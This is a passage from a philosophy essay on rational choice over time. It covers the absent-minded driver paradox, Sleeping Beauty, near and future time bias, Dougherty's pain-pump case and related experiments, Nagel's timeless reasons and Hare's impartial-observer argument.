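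Harman considered a rule like Howard's for a person's own choices, that one should do what one will be glad of and would regret not doing. She left open whether it is true. If there are reasonable aversions that mirror reasonable attachments, someone might reasonably regret the better choice and be glad of the worse one. But she couldn't find a convincing example. Even a parent who endured torture to save a child's life wouldn't reasonably regret doing so.

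Howard's comparison makes sense if we treat future gladness as evidence about a choice. That evidence is weak if we would have been just as glad after a bad choice. *The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case, a machine that alters people's brains so that they want whatever actually happens. Anyone who entered it would be glad she had, and glad of everything else, including every injustice in the world. She would also lose any motivation to change things. The paper concludes that we can't judge a change in someone's desires only by the desires she ends up with. But if we judged it by the desires she started with, growing up would count as a mistake, since adults have almost all given up what they wanted as children. The paper proposes instead that satisfying a desire benefits a person more if its object is worth wanting from her point of view. That would explain why she should stay out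 of the machine, but it requires a standard for desires that doesn't depend on what she wants before or after the change.

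## Choosing without knowing where one is

The argument from the better-informed friend assumes that a later self knows everything the present one knows, and more. But people also lose track of things, as Ines does when she wakes in her tent unsure whether it is the dry Saturday or the wet Sunday. Her uncertainty is self-locating, which means it is about where or when she is in the world, not what the world is like.

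If she only has to decide whether to put on a raincoat, she can weight the two days by her credences as usual. Choosing is harder when someone may face the same choice twice without realising it, and when her first choice affects whether there is a second.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The second motorway exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. He knows all this in the bar, and he also knows that he can't tell the exits apart and that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

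If he can't randomise, he has only two plans. Planning to leave when he sees an exit gets him 0, because he will take the first one. Planning to drive on gets him 1, so that is the better plan. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either, since his plan takes him past both. Leaving is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while driving on is still worth 1, so he now prefers to leave.

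The driver's tastes are the same as they were in the bar, and he was certain then that he would reach an exit. So neither new information nor a change in tastes explains why he reverses his plan, yet the reversal violates dynamic consistency.

His new preference is also unstable. If he always leaves when he sees an exit, he can't have passed one already, so he must be at the first and should drive on. But if he always drives on, he may well be at the second, and leaving looks better again.

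### Planning with a coin

The driver can do better by tossing a biased coin at each exit he reaches. If he continues with probability p each time, his plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

If the driver flips a fair coin at each exit, his expected payoff is 1.25. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which has an expected payoff of 4/3. Randomising doesn't normally help someone who maximises expected utility, since an average of several options can't be better than the best of them. It helps here because the driver needs to do different things at two exits he can't tell apart.

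The coin doesn't remove the conflict. On the best plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so at an exit his credence that it is the first should be 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what he would choose if he could now pick a new probability x for this exit and any later one. Its expected value is

3/5 × (4x − 3x²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3x)

The driver's expected payoff is highest when x, his probability of continuing, is 1/3. Switching to 1/3 is worth 9/5, while keeping to 2/3 is worth 8/5, so he wants to leave more often than he planned. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19 when he evaluates it in the bar.

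This is poor advice for someone who will follow it at every exit. A driver who switches to 1/3 as soon as he sees an exit will do so at the first one, so his expected payoff is V(1/3), which is only 1. The figure of 9/5 is higher because it is based on the assumption that if he is now at the second exit, he got there by following the old plan.

### Controlling only the present choice

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at an exit can decide only what to do there, so he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 there, his options are worth:

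- **Leaving:** 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- **Continuing:** 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

This agreement follows from a relation between changing a whole plan and changing a single act within it. If the driver expects to continue with probability p at the other exit, continuing now is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than leaving now. The numerator is the rate at which the plan's value rises as p increases, and the denominator is the average number of exits he reaches. At the best plan this rate is zero, so continuing and leaving are worth the same. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this relation in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*.

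The reply shows that the driver can keep to his plan without acting against his preferences. But it gives him no reason to keep to it, since anything he does at this exit is worth 8/5. In a draft also called *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) asks how he can then be certain that he will use the right coin at the other exit, where he will be just as indifferent.

The reply also depends on the driver having a coin. Without one, the driver should leave at this exit if he expects to drive on at the other, and drive on here if he expects to leave there. Aumann and colleagues didn't find this version particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) respond in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that it shows the puzzle in its strongest form. They seem to be right, since a person can be rational without being able to randomize.

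They also question the assumption that the driver controls only his present choice. He will face identical circumstances at the next exit, so they see no reason for him to treat a change of mind as a one-off. To show how he might control more, they imagine a program that calculates the best probability of continuing and applies it at each exit. Before it acts, the driver can type Y to accept it or N to replace it, for the rest of the journey, with a program that uses some other probability. Suppose the first program uses 2/3 and the replacement 1/3. If he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit, typing N is worth 9/5 and typing Y 8/5, just as before.

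This shows that a driver could control his later behaviour, but the keyboard also changes the problem, because the replacement program carries information from the first exit to the second, which the driver's memory can't do. If he had known about the keyboard in the bar, he wouldn't have planned to type Y every time. Typing N at random a quarter of the time would have raised the plan's value from 4/3 to 1.375. At an exit, Y and N would then each be worth 5/3 to him, so his plan and his present choice agree again once his planning includes the keyboard.

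Other writers also recover the best plan by changing what the driver controls or believes. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa (1997) argues that we should never model a decision so that the same choice can come up twice on one path. He treats the driver as two agents, either of whom may reach the first exit, and each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. If they behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this game has another solution, in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which is more than the original driver can achieve.

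Joseph Halpern suggests that a driver who reconsiders his plan should assume he is at the first exit, perhaps because he would have changed the plan at the first opportunity. He then compares his options just as he did in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein object that a driver who reviews his plan and decides to keep it has no reason to rule out being at the second exit.

How much a person controls seems to depend on the details of the case. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an officer who can't tell the artillery where the enemy is but can still send the order to fire. An absent-minded driver might also forget where he is but remember a decision, though in the original story he has no way to record one.

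### Why the journey is worth more at an exit

Even a driver who keeps to the best plan values it at 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at an exit. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry 1997) explains this kind of change with a passenger who has no control over the car and can't tell the exits apart. The car leaves the motorway with probability 1/2 at each exit it reaches. At the start, her credence that the car will pass both exits is 1/4. At an exit, she thinks it is twice as likely to be the first as the second, so her credence rises to 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

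Suppose that at the start and at every exit someone offers her a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. The ticket has an expected loss of $5 at the start and an expected gain of $3.33 at an exit. Since she knows at the start that her estimate will change in this way, her credences violate reflection.

She isn't making a mistake, though. At the start she knows where she is, while at an exit she might be at the second, where the ticket is a good buy. If she buys one at every exit, she ends up with one losing ticket half the time, two losing tickets a quarter of the time and two winning tickets a quarter of the time, for an average gain of $5. So she should refuse the ticket at the start and buy it at the exits. The driver's 8/5 is a similar average of his plan's value from the first exit, 4/3, and from the second, 2.

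Rabinowicz (2003), in *Remarks on the absentminded driver*, accepts that the driver's evaluation changes but thinks that any danger of his abandoning the plan is only apparent. He is right about the original problem, but the change can matter if the driver has other options. Suppose that at every exit someone offers him a guaranteed 1.5 to end the trip there. In the bar, he should plan to accept at the first exit, since 1.5 is more than the 4/3 he can expect from tossing his coin. But suppose he is in the habit of refusing and tossing the coin. At an exit, he values refusing at 8/5, which is more than 1.5, so he refuses. His habit passes the test that Aumann and colleagues propose, although it leaves him worse off on average than accepting would.

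Tewolde and colleagues prove that no single act can improve the best plan, but that a plan can pass this test and still be worse than another. Aumann and colleagues can accept this, because they think the driver can coordinate his choices only at the planning stage. He can use their test to decide whether to stick to a good plan, but not to find one.

### How likely is the first exit?

Everyone so far has used a credence of 3/5 that the driver is at the first exit, but that figure is disputed, usually by way of a simpler problem called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and, after erasing her memory of Monday, again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

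Thirders, such as Adam Elga, say that Sleeping Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, because only a third of her awakenings would follow heads if the experiment were repeated many times. Halfers, such as David Lewis, say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake.

For the driver, passing the first exit is like the coin landing tails, because he then wonders a second time where he is. If he continues with probability p, a thirder's credence that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + p), or 3/5 on the best plan. A halfer gives each complete journey the probability it had in the bar and divides that equally among the exits reached on the journey, so the credence is 1 − p/2, or 2/3 on the best plan.

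The choice between evidential and causal decision theory also matters. Aumann and colleagues reason causally, since they hold the driver's behaviour at the other exit fixed. An evidential decision theorist takes what the driver does now as evidence of what he does at every exit, including one he may already have passed. Schwarz calculates that continuing with probability x is then worth (8x − 6x²)/(1 + x) to a thirder, which is highest when x is about 0.53. It is worth 4x − 3x² to a halfer, the same as it was in the bar.

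The following table shows what a driver who has been using the best plan would think of it at an exit:

| Credences | What the present choice bears on | Is anything better than continuing with probability 2/3? |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | This exit and any later one (Piccione and Rubinstein's first test) | Yes: 1/3, worth 1.8 instead of 1.6 |
| Thirding | This exit only (causal) | No |
| Thirding | Every exit (evidential) | Yes: about 0.53, worth 1.67 instead of 1.6 |
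| Halfing | This exit only (causal) | Yes: driving on for certain, worth 1.67, while leaving is worth 1.33 |
| Halfing | Every exit (evidential) | No |

Schwarz concluded in 2008 that the paradox is a reason to be a halfer. Baratgin and Walliser (2010), in *Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver*, reinterpret the driver's problem and find that it supports thirding. The table suggests that the problem can't decide the matter alone, because each rule for credences keeps the plan stable when combined with the right decision theory. Tewolde and colleagues show more generally that the best plan always passes the test for causal thirders and for evidential agents who use a general form of halfing.

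Betting arguments face the same difficulty. Piccione and Rubinstein describe what amounts to a bet for Beauty that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. A halfer who considers each awakening separately will accept it every time. She then gains $1.10 after heads but loses $2 after tails, for an average loss of 45 cents. An evidential halfer avoids this loss because she realises that if the coin landed tails and she accepts now, she will accept on both days.

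*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing in this way and argues that causal decision theory doesn't suit the problem. But Conitzer, in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs bets on which evidential decision theorists lose as well. By contrast, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that causal thirders always maximise their total expected payout when the payments from separate awakenings add up. That is a practical advantage for thirding, but a halfer can reply that a rule for betting well across several awakenings needn't give the correct credence at any one of them.

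In a later post, *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz traces the disagreement to whether any rational requirements link a person's beliefs at different times. If some do, he thinks halfing is the most plausible answer, because Beauty should keep her credence from Sunday unless she has a reason to change it. If rationality concerns only how her beliefs fit her evidence at each moment, the answer is thirding.

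### Whose point of view counts

Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, but they think it obvious that an agent should commit to the best plan. This is easiest to accept when the agent is a team. In 1957 the mathematician John Isbell interpreted forgetful decision-makers as organisations whose members share the same interests but can't pass on everything they know. If head office has to send identical instructions to two branches, it should choose the instructions that work best overall, even if a branch manager who wonders which branch she is in would value them differently.

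Some artificial agents are in a similar position. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that takes over after a serious human error but is not allowed to store information about the driver, and a program that runs as many separate copies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that such agents should judge each act by its effect on the value of the whole plan, while people may care more about how an act affects their present selves.

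It is less clear that people should be treated differently here. The driver at the exit wants what he wanted in the bar, and he has no separate interests that the plan sacrifices. If he settles on a different probability, he will use it at every exit he reaches, and on average he will get home less often or end up somewhere worse. He can reasonably think the journey looks better than it did in the bar and still keep to the probability he chose there.

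## How preferences vary with position in time

The absent-minded driver has lost track of where he is, but at six on Saturday morning Ines knows exactly what time it is. She has also learned nothing about the hills since Monday. The only change is that the warm bed is here now, while the pleasure of the walk is still some hours away.

*Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025) discusses two time biases. Near bias is a preference for good experiences to come sooner and bad ones later. Future bias is a preference for pleasures to lie ahead and pains to be over. The opposing view, temporal neutrality, is that a rational person gives equal experiences equal weight whenever they happen. The dispute concerns only pure time bias, which is caring about an experience's timing for its own sake. Temporal neutrality still allows someone to prefer dinner tonight to a voucher for next year because the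 restaurant might close.

### Two ways to discount

To discount a good is to give it less weight because it is further off. If A is the size of a pleasure and D is the delay in days, the two standard formulas for its present value are:

Exponential: V = A × δᴰ

Hyperbolic: V = A / (1 + kD)

Here δ is a number between 0 and 1, and k is a positive number that sets how steeply value falls. Suppose Ines can have a treat worth 10 on one day or a treat worth 15 on the next. The table gives their present values with k = 1 and δ = 0.8.

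| Days until the smaller treat | Hyperbolic: 10 sooner | Hyperbolic: 15 a day later | Exponential: 10 sooner | Exponential: 15 a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 12 |

If Ines discounts hyperbolically, she prefers the larger treat when the smaller one is ten days away, but prefers the smaller one when she could have it immediately. A trader could therefore use her as a money pump. If she discounts exponentially, her preference doesn't change as the treats get closer.

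People's answers to questions about money seem to fit hyperbolic discounting better than exponential discounting. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler reported that subjects valued $15 now the same as $30 in three months, $60 in a year or $100 in three years. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 277%, 139% and 63%. But the subjects may have doubted that they would get the later payments.

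Uncertainty alone can produce the hyperbolic formula. Suppose Ines doesn't discount, but thinks there is a constant daily risk, of unknown size, that someone will cancel the treats. If she spreads her credence over the possible risks in one simple way, her credence that the offer will survive D days is 1/(1 + D). From ten days away, she values the treats at 0.91 and 1.25, as before. But if the offer is still open ten days later, she has evidence that the risk is low. Her credence that it will last another day is now 11/12, so waiting is worth 13.75 and she sticks to her plan. A hyperbolic curve therefore doesn't by itself show that someone will reverse her preferences.

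### Which discounting keeps plans stable

Robert Strotz, the economist who recommended sophisticated choice, showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that prevents these reversals. Let f(D) be the weight Ines gives to a pleasure D days away. Her choice between a pleasure D days away and another a day later depends on their sizes and on the ratio f(D + 1)/f(D). She prefers a later pleasure of 15 to an earlier one of 10 if this ratio is above 2/3. With the hyperbolic formula, the ratio is 11/12 from ten days away and 1/2 on the day, so she changes her mind. If the ratio varies, some pair of pleasures will produce a reversal. To prevent reversals, the ratio must therefore be a constant, δ, which makes f(D) equal to δᴰ.

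The proof assumes that Ines discounts a given delay in the same way whatever the date, a condition that Podgorski calls Stationarity. Suppose that on Monday she gives Tuesday's pleasures half weight and Wednesday's a third. She prefers 10 on Wednesday to 6 on Tuesday, by 3.3 to 3. If she still gives the next day half weight when Tuesday comes, the 10 will be worth 5 and she will prefer the 6. But if she has become more patient and gives the next day two thirds, the 10 will be worth 6.7 and she will still prefer it.

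So a hyperbolic discounter could avoid reversals by changing how she discounts. Arif Ahmed objects that a person's concern for her future shouldn't depend on how long she has already lived. Podgorski replies that such a change could be permissible even if no reason requires it. This seems right, but it doesn't help Ines, who is still in bed on Saturday morning because she hasn't become more patient since Monday.

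### What is wrong with a steady rate

The stability of these preferences is only a weak reason to have them. With δ = 0.8, Ines would choose a pleasure of 1 today over a pleasure of 9 in ten days. She would never want to reverse this choice before the later date, but she would end up with much less pleasure. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a mere difference in time is not a reasonable ground for caring more about one moment than another.

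Podgorski's example of Garfield makes the same point without any discounting. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than one with anaesthetic on a Monday, only because he hates being in pain on Mondays. His preference is the same whatever day it is, so no trader can exploit it, yet something seems wrong with him. The natural objection is that the day of the week gives him no reason to care more or less about pain. Humeans can answer that fundamental preferences don't need reasons, and some other philosophers think Garfield's desire itself gives him a reason. Anyone who accepts either answer will find it hard to object to a steady discount rate.

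Derek Parfit and others offer a better defence of discounting. They hold that a person's concern for her later self should depend on how much the two share in memories, beliefs and values, and this overlap usually shrinks over time. Podgorski tests the idea by imagining a patient, Jekyll, who needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that will replace his memories and personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it under the pill's effects. If weaker connections justified less concern, Jekyll might reasonably choose the two hours, but Podgorski thinks he clearly shouldn't.

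Even if the defence works, it doesn't support exponential discounting, because psychological connections don't weaken at a constant rate. Someone who develops Alzheimer's disease loses them much faster, and a student who briefly becomes a fervent socialist may have more in common with herself in ten years than with herself next month. So the best reason for discounting supports a pattern that may well lead to preference reversals.

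### Pain that is already over

In a case described by Parfit, you wake up in hospital with no memory of the last day. Surgeons there perform a painful operation without anaesthetic and then give the patient a drug that makes her forget it. A nurse tells you that you either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later, but she doesn't yet know which. Parfit expects you to hope that you had the ten-hour operation, although your life as a whole would then contain far more pain.

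Before either operation, you would have preferred the single hour, and you could have predicted that your preference would change once the longer operation was in the past. This violates Desire Reflection, but many philosophers think it entirely reasonable. Some, including Chris Heathwood, even think it reasonable to prefer any amount of past pain to the slightest future pain.

Near bias affects what people do. Future bias can too, although it seems to affect only what they hope for, since nobody can move a pain into the past. *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty, 2011) describes a case in which future bias leads a patient to choose more pain. The patient is also risk-averse, which here means that she will always accept at least a slight increase in her expected pain to narrow the gap between the two outcomes of a fifty-fifty gamble.

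A patient is equally likely to have either of two courses of surgery. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course involves three hours of pain on Thursday. On Monday a doctor offers her a pill that will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. She takes it because it narrows the difference in total pain between the courses from two hours to one and adds only a minute to her expected pain.

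By Wednesday, amnesia prevents her from knowing whether she had surgery on Tuesday. She no longer cares about Tuesday's pain, so she now hopes she is on the early course, which would leave her with the shorter operation on Thursday. The doctor offers a second pill, which adds 30 minutes on the early course and removes 30 on the late one. This narrows the gap in future pain without changing the expected amount, so she takes it too. Her total pain over the week is as follows:

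| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| No pills | 5 h | 3 h |
| First pill only | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min |
| Both pills | 5 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min |

On either course, she suffers an extra minute on Thursday and gains nothing. Knowing the doctor's plan doesn't help, because each time she prefers to take the pill on offer whether or not she takes the other one. Sophisticated choice therefore leads to the same result, though a resolute patient could refuse both pills.

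### Whether the bias is to blame

Dougherty considers four responses. We could deny that a patient is irrational just because someone can exploit her in this way. Or we could blame her risk aversion, her future bias, or only the combination of the two. He tentatively blames future bias.

Dougherty's main reason is that a person who endorses her preferences throughout should act on them as a single agent. This also answers an earlier doubt about applying money pumps to changing preferences. When a liberal becomes a conservative in middle age, she no longer endorses her old politics, so her earlier and later choices needn't be consistent. The patient, however, endorses both her preferences. On Wednesday she still thinks it was right on Monday to care about Tuesday's pain, and right to stop caring once it was over.

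Podgorski thinks this is the most promising form of the argument but can't find a suitable meaning for "endorse". It can't mean wanting to have the preference later. Someone who cares more about today than tomorrow, but equally about all later days, should want to be neutral by next year, since that would best serve her present preferences. It also can't mean believing that the preference is rational, since a person could have good evidence for that belief even if it were false.

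Christian Tarsney showed that future bias can affect choices without risk aversion, though his simplest case involves time travel. A demon has given Tim so many electric shocks that he has lost count. If Tim now gives himself one more, the demon will send a message back in time that sets the number of earlier shocks at 10,000. If he refuses, the message will set it at 10,005. A future-biased Tim refuses, which Tarsney finds reasonable.

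Podgorski adds an offer on the first day to make three early shocks painless in return for two extra shocks at the end. Tim accepts because all these shocks are still to come. He ends up with 10,004 painful shocks, but he could have had 10,001 if he had rejected the offer and pressed the button. Tarsney can replace the time machine with a version of Newcomb's problem, but then the result depends on evidential decision theory.

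Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan use regret, meaning a preference that one had chosen differently, to argue for neutrality. Jack wins a free meal at a French restaurant and can have it on any night that week. If he is future-biased and goes on Monday, he will wish on Tuesday that the meal were still to come. He would have the same regret about any other night except the last. Greene and Sullivan hold that a person may rationally reject an option she knows she will regret for one she will never regret. Jack could therefore rationally put off the meal until the last night, even if the food would be worse by then. They think this is absurd and blame future bias.

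But Podgorski points out that if the last meal would be worse, Jack will regret choosing it as soon as he makes the choice, while both meals are still ahead of him. If the meals are equally good, saving his until last is not very odd. A reply in *The History and Philosophy of Tense-logic* (2023) adds that regrets change over time and come in degrees, so Jack can compare one regret with another. The scheduling argument seems weaker than Dougherty's because it depends on a rule that lets avoiding regret override everything else Jack cares about.

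In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty later argued that a rational person must have an exchange rate between pleasures or pains and other kinds of goods. Future bias makes such a rate hard to keep. Suppose Ines thinks finishing a marathon is worth three hours of pain. If past pain stops mattering to her but past achievements don't, the same race will seem much more worthwhile once it is over.

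### Defences of future bias

The simplest defence of caring less about past pain than future pain is that neutrality between them seems bizarre. If the nurse said that your operation was still to come, it would be very strange not to mind. Dougherty feels this too, but his only explanation of why past pain should matter less is that it is over and done with, which is circular.

Since Arthur Prior's work in 1959, some philosophers have tried to explain future bias by the nature of time. If time really passes, the past and the future may differ in a way that left and right do not. Podgorski argues that the main theories of this kind don't help. If only the present is real, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past is real and the future isn't, past pains should matter more. Future bias would fit a theory on which the future is real and the past isn't, but almost nobody holds it.

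Any defence that appeals to time itself also faces a difficulty. Suppose a patient can either have a one-hour operation tomorrow or travel to the Middle Ages and have a two-hour operation there. The longer operation would be in the past, but she would still have to go through it, and hardly anyone would think she should choose it. We seem to care instead about the order of our own experiences.

Todd Karhu appeals to the fact that a person's later experiences depend on her present state of mind, while her earlier ones do not. But her present state of mind also depends on her earlier experiences, and Podgorski sees no reason to care more about the selves we affect than about the selves who affected us. A teacher's influence on her students doesn't give her a reason to care more about them than about her own teachers.

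So neither side has a good explanation of its view. Defenders of future bias have a very strong intuition that they can't justify, while its critics rely on arguments with disputable premises. I think the intuition still has some weight even without an explanation, since the case for treating all times alike also depends on finding some preferences, such as Garfield's, obviously arbitrary.

### Experiments on future bias

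Researchers have tested whether people share Parfit's intuition. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Greene and his co-workers asked participants to imagine an astronaut whose ship serves bland meals every day except one, when it serves either her favourite meal or the one she most dislikes. She can't remember whether this has happened yet. Most participants preferred the favourite meal to be tomorrow and the disliked meal to have been yesterday. In a later study, most still preferred bad events to be in the past, even when the choice was between ten past events and one future event.

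The results are less uniform for pleasures and for other people. Greene et al. (2021) expected future bias to be stronger when people considered their own lives, but didn't find that difference when the past and future amounts were unequal. They did find a difference between good and bad events. *Why are people so darn past biased?* summarizes related work as showing that future bias tends to be stronger for bad events than good ones, for pleasures and pains than for other goods, and for oneself than for others. These findings don't show that people are generally biased only about their own pains. Wheeler, in a dissertation, found that people preferred pain to be in the past both for themselves and for others.

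An earlier experiment by Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson suggested a sharper contrast. Participants thought they should be paid 60% more for boring work they had yet to do than for the same work already done, but they made no such distinction when the worker was someone else. Pay is an indirect measure, however, because people's views about fair wages may have little to do with when they would rather suffer.

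The strength of the bias also depends on memory. In 2020, Ruth Lee and her co-workers asked adults whether they would rather be a character who had recently had a painful injection or one who would soon have one. The adults preferred the injection to be over, but typically gave up this preference once the past involved more pain than the future. Parfit's patient, however, will never remember her operation. When Lee's group added permanent amnesia in 2022, most adults hoped for ten painful events in the past rather than one in the future. They showed no clear preference when the memories were about to return.

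Shardlow and colleagues therefore separated the pain from the memory of it. They had participants compare options such as one hour of pain that they would remember and ten hours that they wouldn't, with both in the past or both in the future. The memory appeared to matter more when the pain was in the past. Participants also differed widely in their preferences, in their reasons for them and in how much they would give up to satisfy them. So people who choose less pain in the future over more in the past may do so to avoid living with a bad memory, which is itself a future experience, rather than because they are neutral about time.

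Another study, *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, tested Dougherty's case on 100 philosophy undergraduates, 75 of whom answered all the comprehension questions correctly. Of these, 69 initially preferred the late course. Thirty-seven (49.3%) took the first pill, 34 (45.3%) took the second, and 19 (25.3%) took both, which left them with an extra minute of pain. The two choices were not significantly associated.

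The study treats taking the second pill as a sign of future bias, but this is doubtful. That pill appeals only to someone who is future-biased and also dislikes risk, so a future-biased student who didn't mind risk would have had no reason to take it. And the 15 students who took only the second pill might have been willing to accept insurance when it added no pain but not when it added a minute of it. So 45.3% is not a good estimate of how many students were future-biased, though 25.3% is a fair estimate of how many someone could exploit in this way.

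### What such findings can show

The findings can weaken arguments that rely on claims about what people prefer, even though a preference isn't rational just because it is common. For example, some critics have called future bias suspiciously selective because they thought people have it only about their own pleasures and pains. If people also have it to some extent about other goods and other people, this criticism fails.

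Findings could also support or undermine the intuition behind Parfit's case. For instance, if people stopped being future-biased once they imagined being able to change the past, we might suspect that the bias comes from a habit of ignoring what we can't affect. Andrew Latham and his colleagues found that imagining this reduced the bias but didn't remove it. However, as Podgorski notes, the experiments have mostly asked people what they prefer, not whether they think the preference is reasonable. People can have preferences that they think they shouldn't have.

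*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* takes a more practical approach, judging a preference largely by whether it tends to leave people worse off. By that standard, the experiment gives no reason to blame future bias rather than risk aversion, since about half of the people with either preference also had the other. The paper also questions whether we need to blame either. Each preference in a cycle is acceptable by itself, and the same might be true of future bias and risk aversion. Dougherty worries that we can see what is wrong with a cycle, but nobody has explained what is wrong with combining these two attitudes except that it leads to a loss.

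### Timeless reasons

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel defends concern for the future without appealing to exploitation. He argues against the Humean view that a person's reasons for action come from her present desires. According to MacIntosh's *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001), Nagel thinks this view has absurd results. Suppose Ines knows on Monday that she will want dry feet on Saturday, but doesn't yet care. On the Humean view, she has no reason to buy boots. She might even have a reason to give her old boots away, even though she knows that on Saturday she will have a reason to try to get them back.

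Nagel also imagines someone who now wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow but knows that he won't want it then. On the Humean view, he has a reason to make sure he'll have one, which Nagel thinks is clearly irrational. Nagel concludes that reasons are timeless. If Ines will have a reason on Saturday to have dry feet, then she already has a reason on Monday to bring this about. If she ignored it, she would be treating her future self as less real than her present one.

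Humeans can reply that most people already care about their futures, and that this present desire is enough to explain why Ines should buy the boots. But then someone without that desire would have no reason to be prudent. MacIntosh tries to improve on this reply by arguing that a person's present desires limit which desires she may rationally acquire. If Ines wants something, she has a reason to do whatever would help her get it, and this usually includes continuing to want it. She should change a desire only if changing it would help satisfy the desires she has now. For example, a prisoner who wants a shorter sentence should come to care about keeping agreements if others will help him only on that condition. A rational person's present and future desires will therefore conflict much less than Nagel supposes.

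This reply gives Humeans a reason to criticise the reversal on Saturday morning. On Monday, Ines preferred the walk, and losing that preference made her less likely to go. But by the same rule, Humeans would also have to criticise her for gradually losing interest in hills over ten years, since that change did nothing to satisfy her earlier love of them. Most people would find this much too strict. Nagel's view requires only that she take account of reasons she expects to have, not that her old desires last. But it has difficulty with later reasons that depend on attachments an agent hasn't yet formed, like the young mother's love for her child.

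The two views also differ on someone who has always discounted exponentially. She prefers a pleasure of 1 today to a pleasure of 9 in ten days, and her ranking of the two never changes as the dates approach. MacIntosh's rule gives no grounds to criticise her, because her earlier and later desires agree. If reasons are timeless, she is making a mistake, because the reason to want the larger pleasure is as strong today as it will be in ten days.

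## Judging from another person's position

Nagel used timeless reasons as a model for concern about other people. If Ines ignores a reason because it is a stranger's, she treats the stranger as less real than herself. To take account of other people's reasons, she has to work out how things look from their position, which she can do in two ways.

Suppose Ines's friend Pavel, who has a bad knee, is coming on Saturday's walk. Ines can imagine doing the walk with his knee but her own love of hills, in which case the view from the top makes up for the painful descent. Or she can imagine having his tastes as well. Pavel doesn't care about views, so nothing makes up for the pain.

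The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi built similar theories that differ in whether the observer keeps her own preferences, as Mongin explains in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001). In 1945 Vickrey imagined someone who chooses between societies using her own preferences, without knowing what her income would be. From 1955 Harsanyi required that she also not know whose tastes she would have. Mongin thinks only Harsanyi's version can support a moral judgement, because Vickrey's observer still judges by her own preferences. An example of Amartya Sen's shows the difference. Suppose we compare a devout Muslim who has eaten pork with a devout Hindu who has eaten beef. An observer who keeps her own secular tastes will see nothing wrong with either meal. To judge which person is worse off, she has to imagine holding each one's faith and breaking its law.

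### Hare's argument

Hare's argument in *Moral Thinking* relies on the second kind of imagining. A motorist wants to move someone's bicycle to make room for his car, and the cyclist mildly objects. Hare holds that moral judgements are universal prescriptions, so if the motorist judges that he ought to move the bicycle, he must accept the same treatment in an exactly similar case in which he is the cyclist and has the cyclist's desires. Hare claims that once the motorist fully represents the cyclist's aversion, he will have an equally strong aversion to being treated this way in the cyclist's place. The motorist then has both preferences himself and can weigh them as he would if he owned both the bicycle and the car.

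In 1988 the philosopher Allan Gibbard isolated the main step in this argument and called it Conditional Reflection. Under this principle, if a person fully knows what she would prefer in a hypothetical case, she must now have a preference of the same direction and strength about that case. The principle resembles Desire Reflection but concerns another person's position instead of a later time. It requires her to form a preference about the hypothetical case, but she need not change her mind about the actual one.

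Hare thought that Conditional Reflection was true because of what "I" means. On his view, calling a person in an imagined case "I" partly endorses that person's preferences. But understanding a preference doesn't seem to require sharing it. Ines may know that she would want to hurt people if she were a sadist, without now wanting to hurt people in that case. Mongin distinguishes sympathy, in which another person's situation affects one's own welfare, from empathy, which gives a person knowledge that she can use for any purpose. For example, a swindler may know exactly how much his victim wants to keep her savings.

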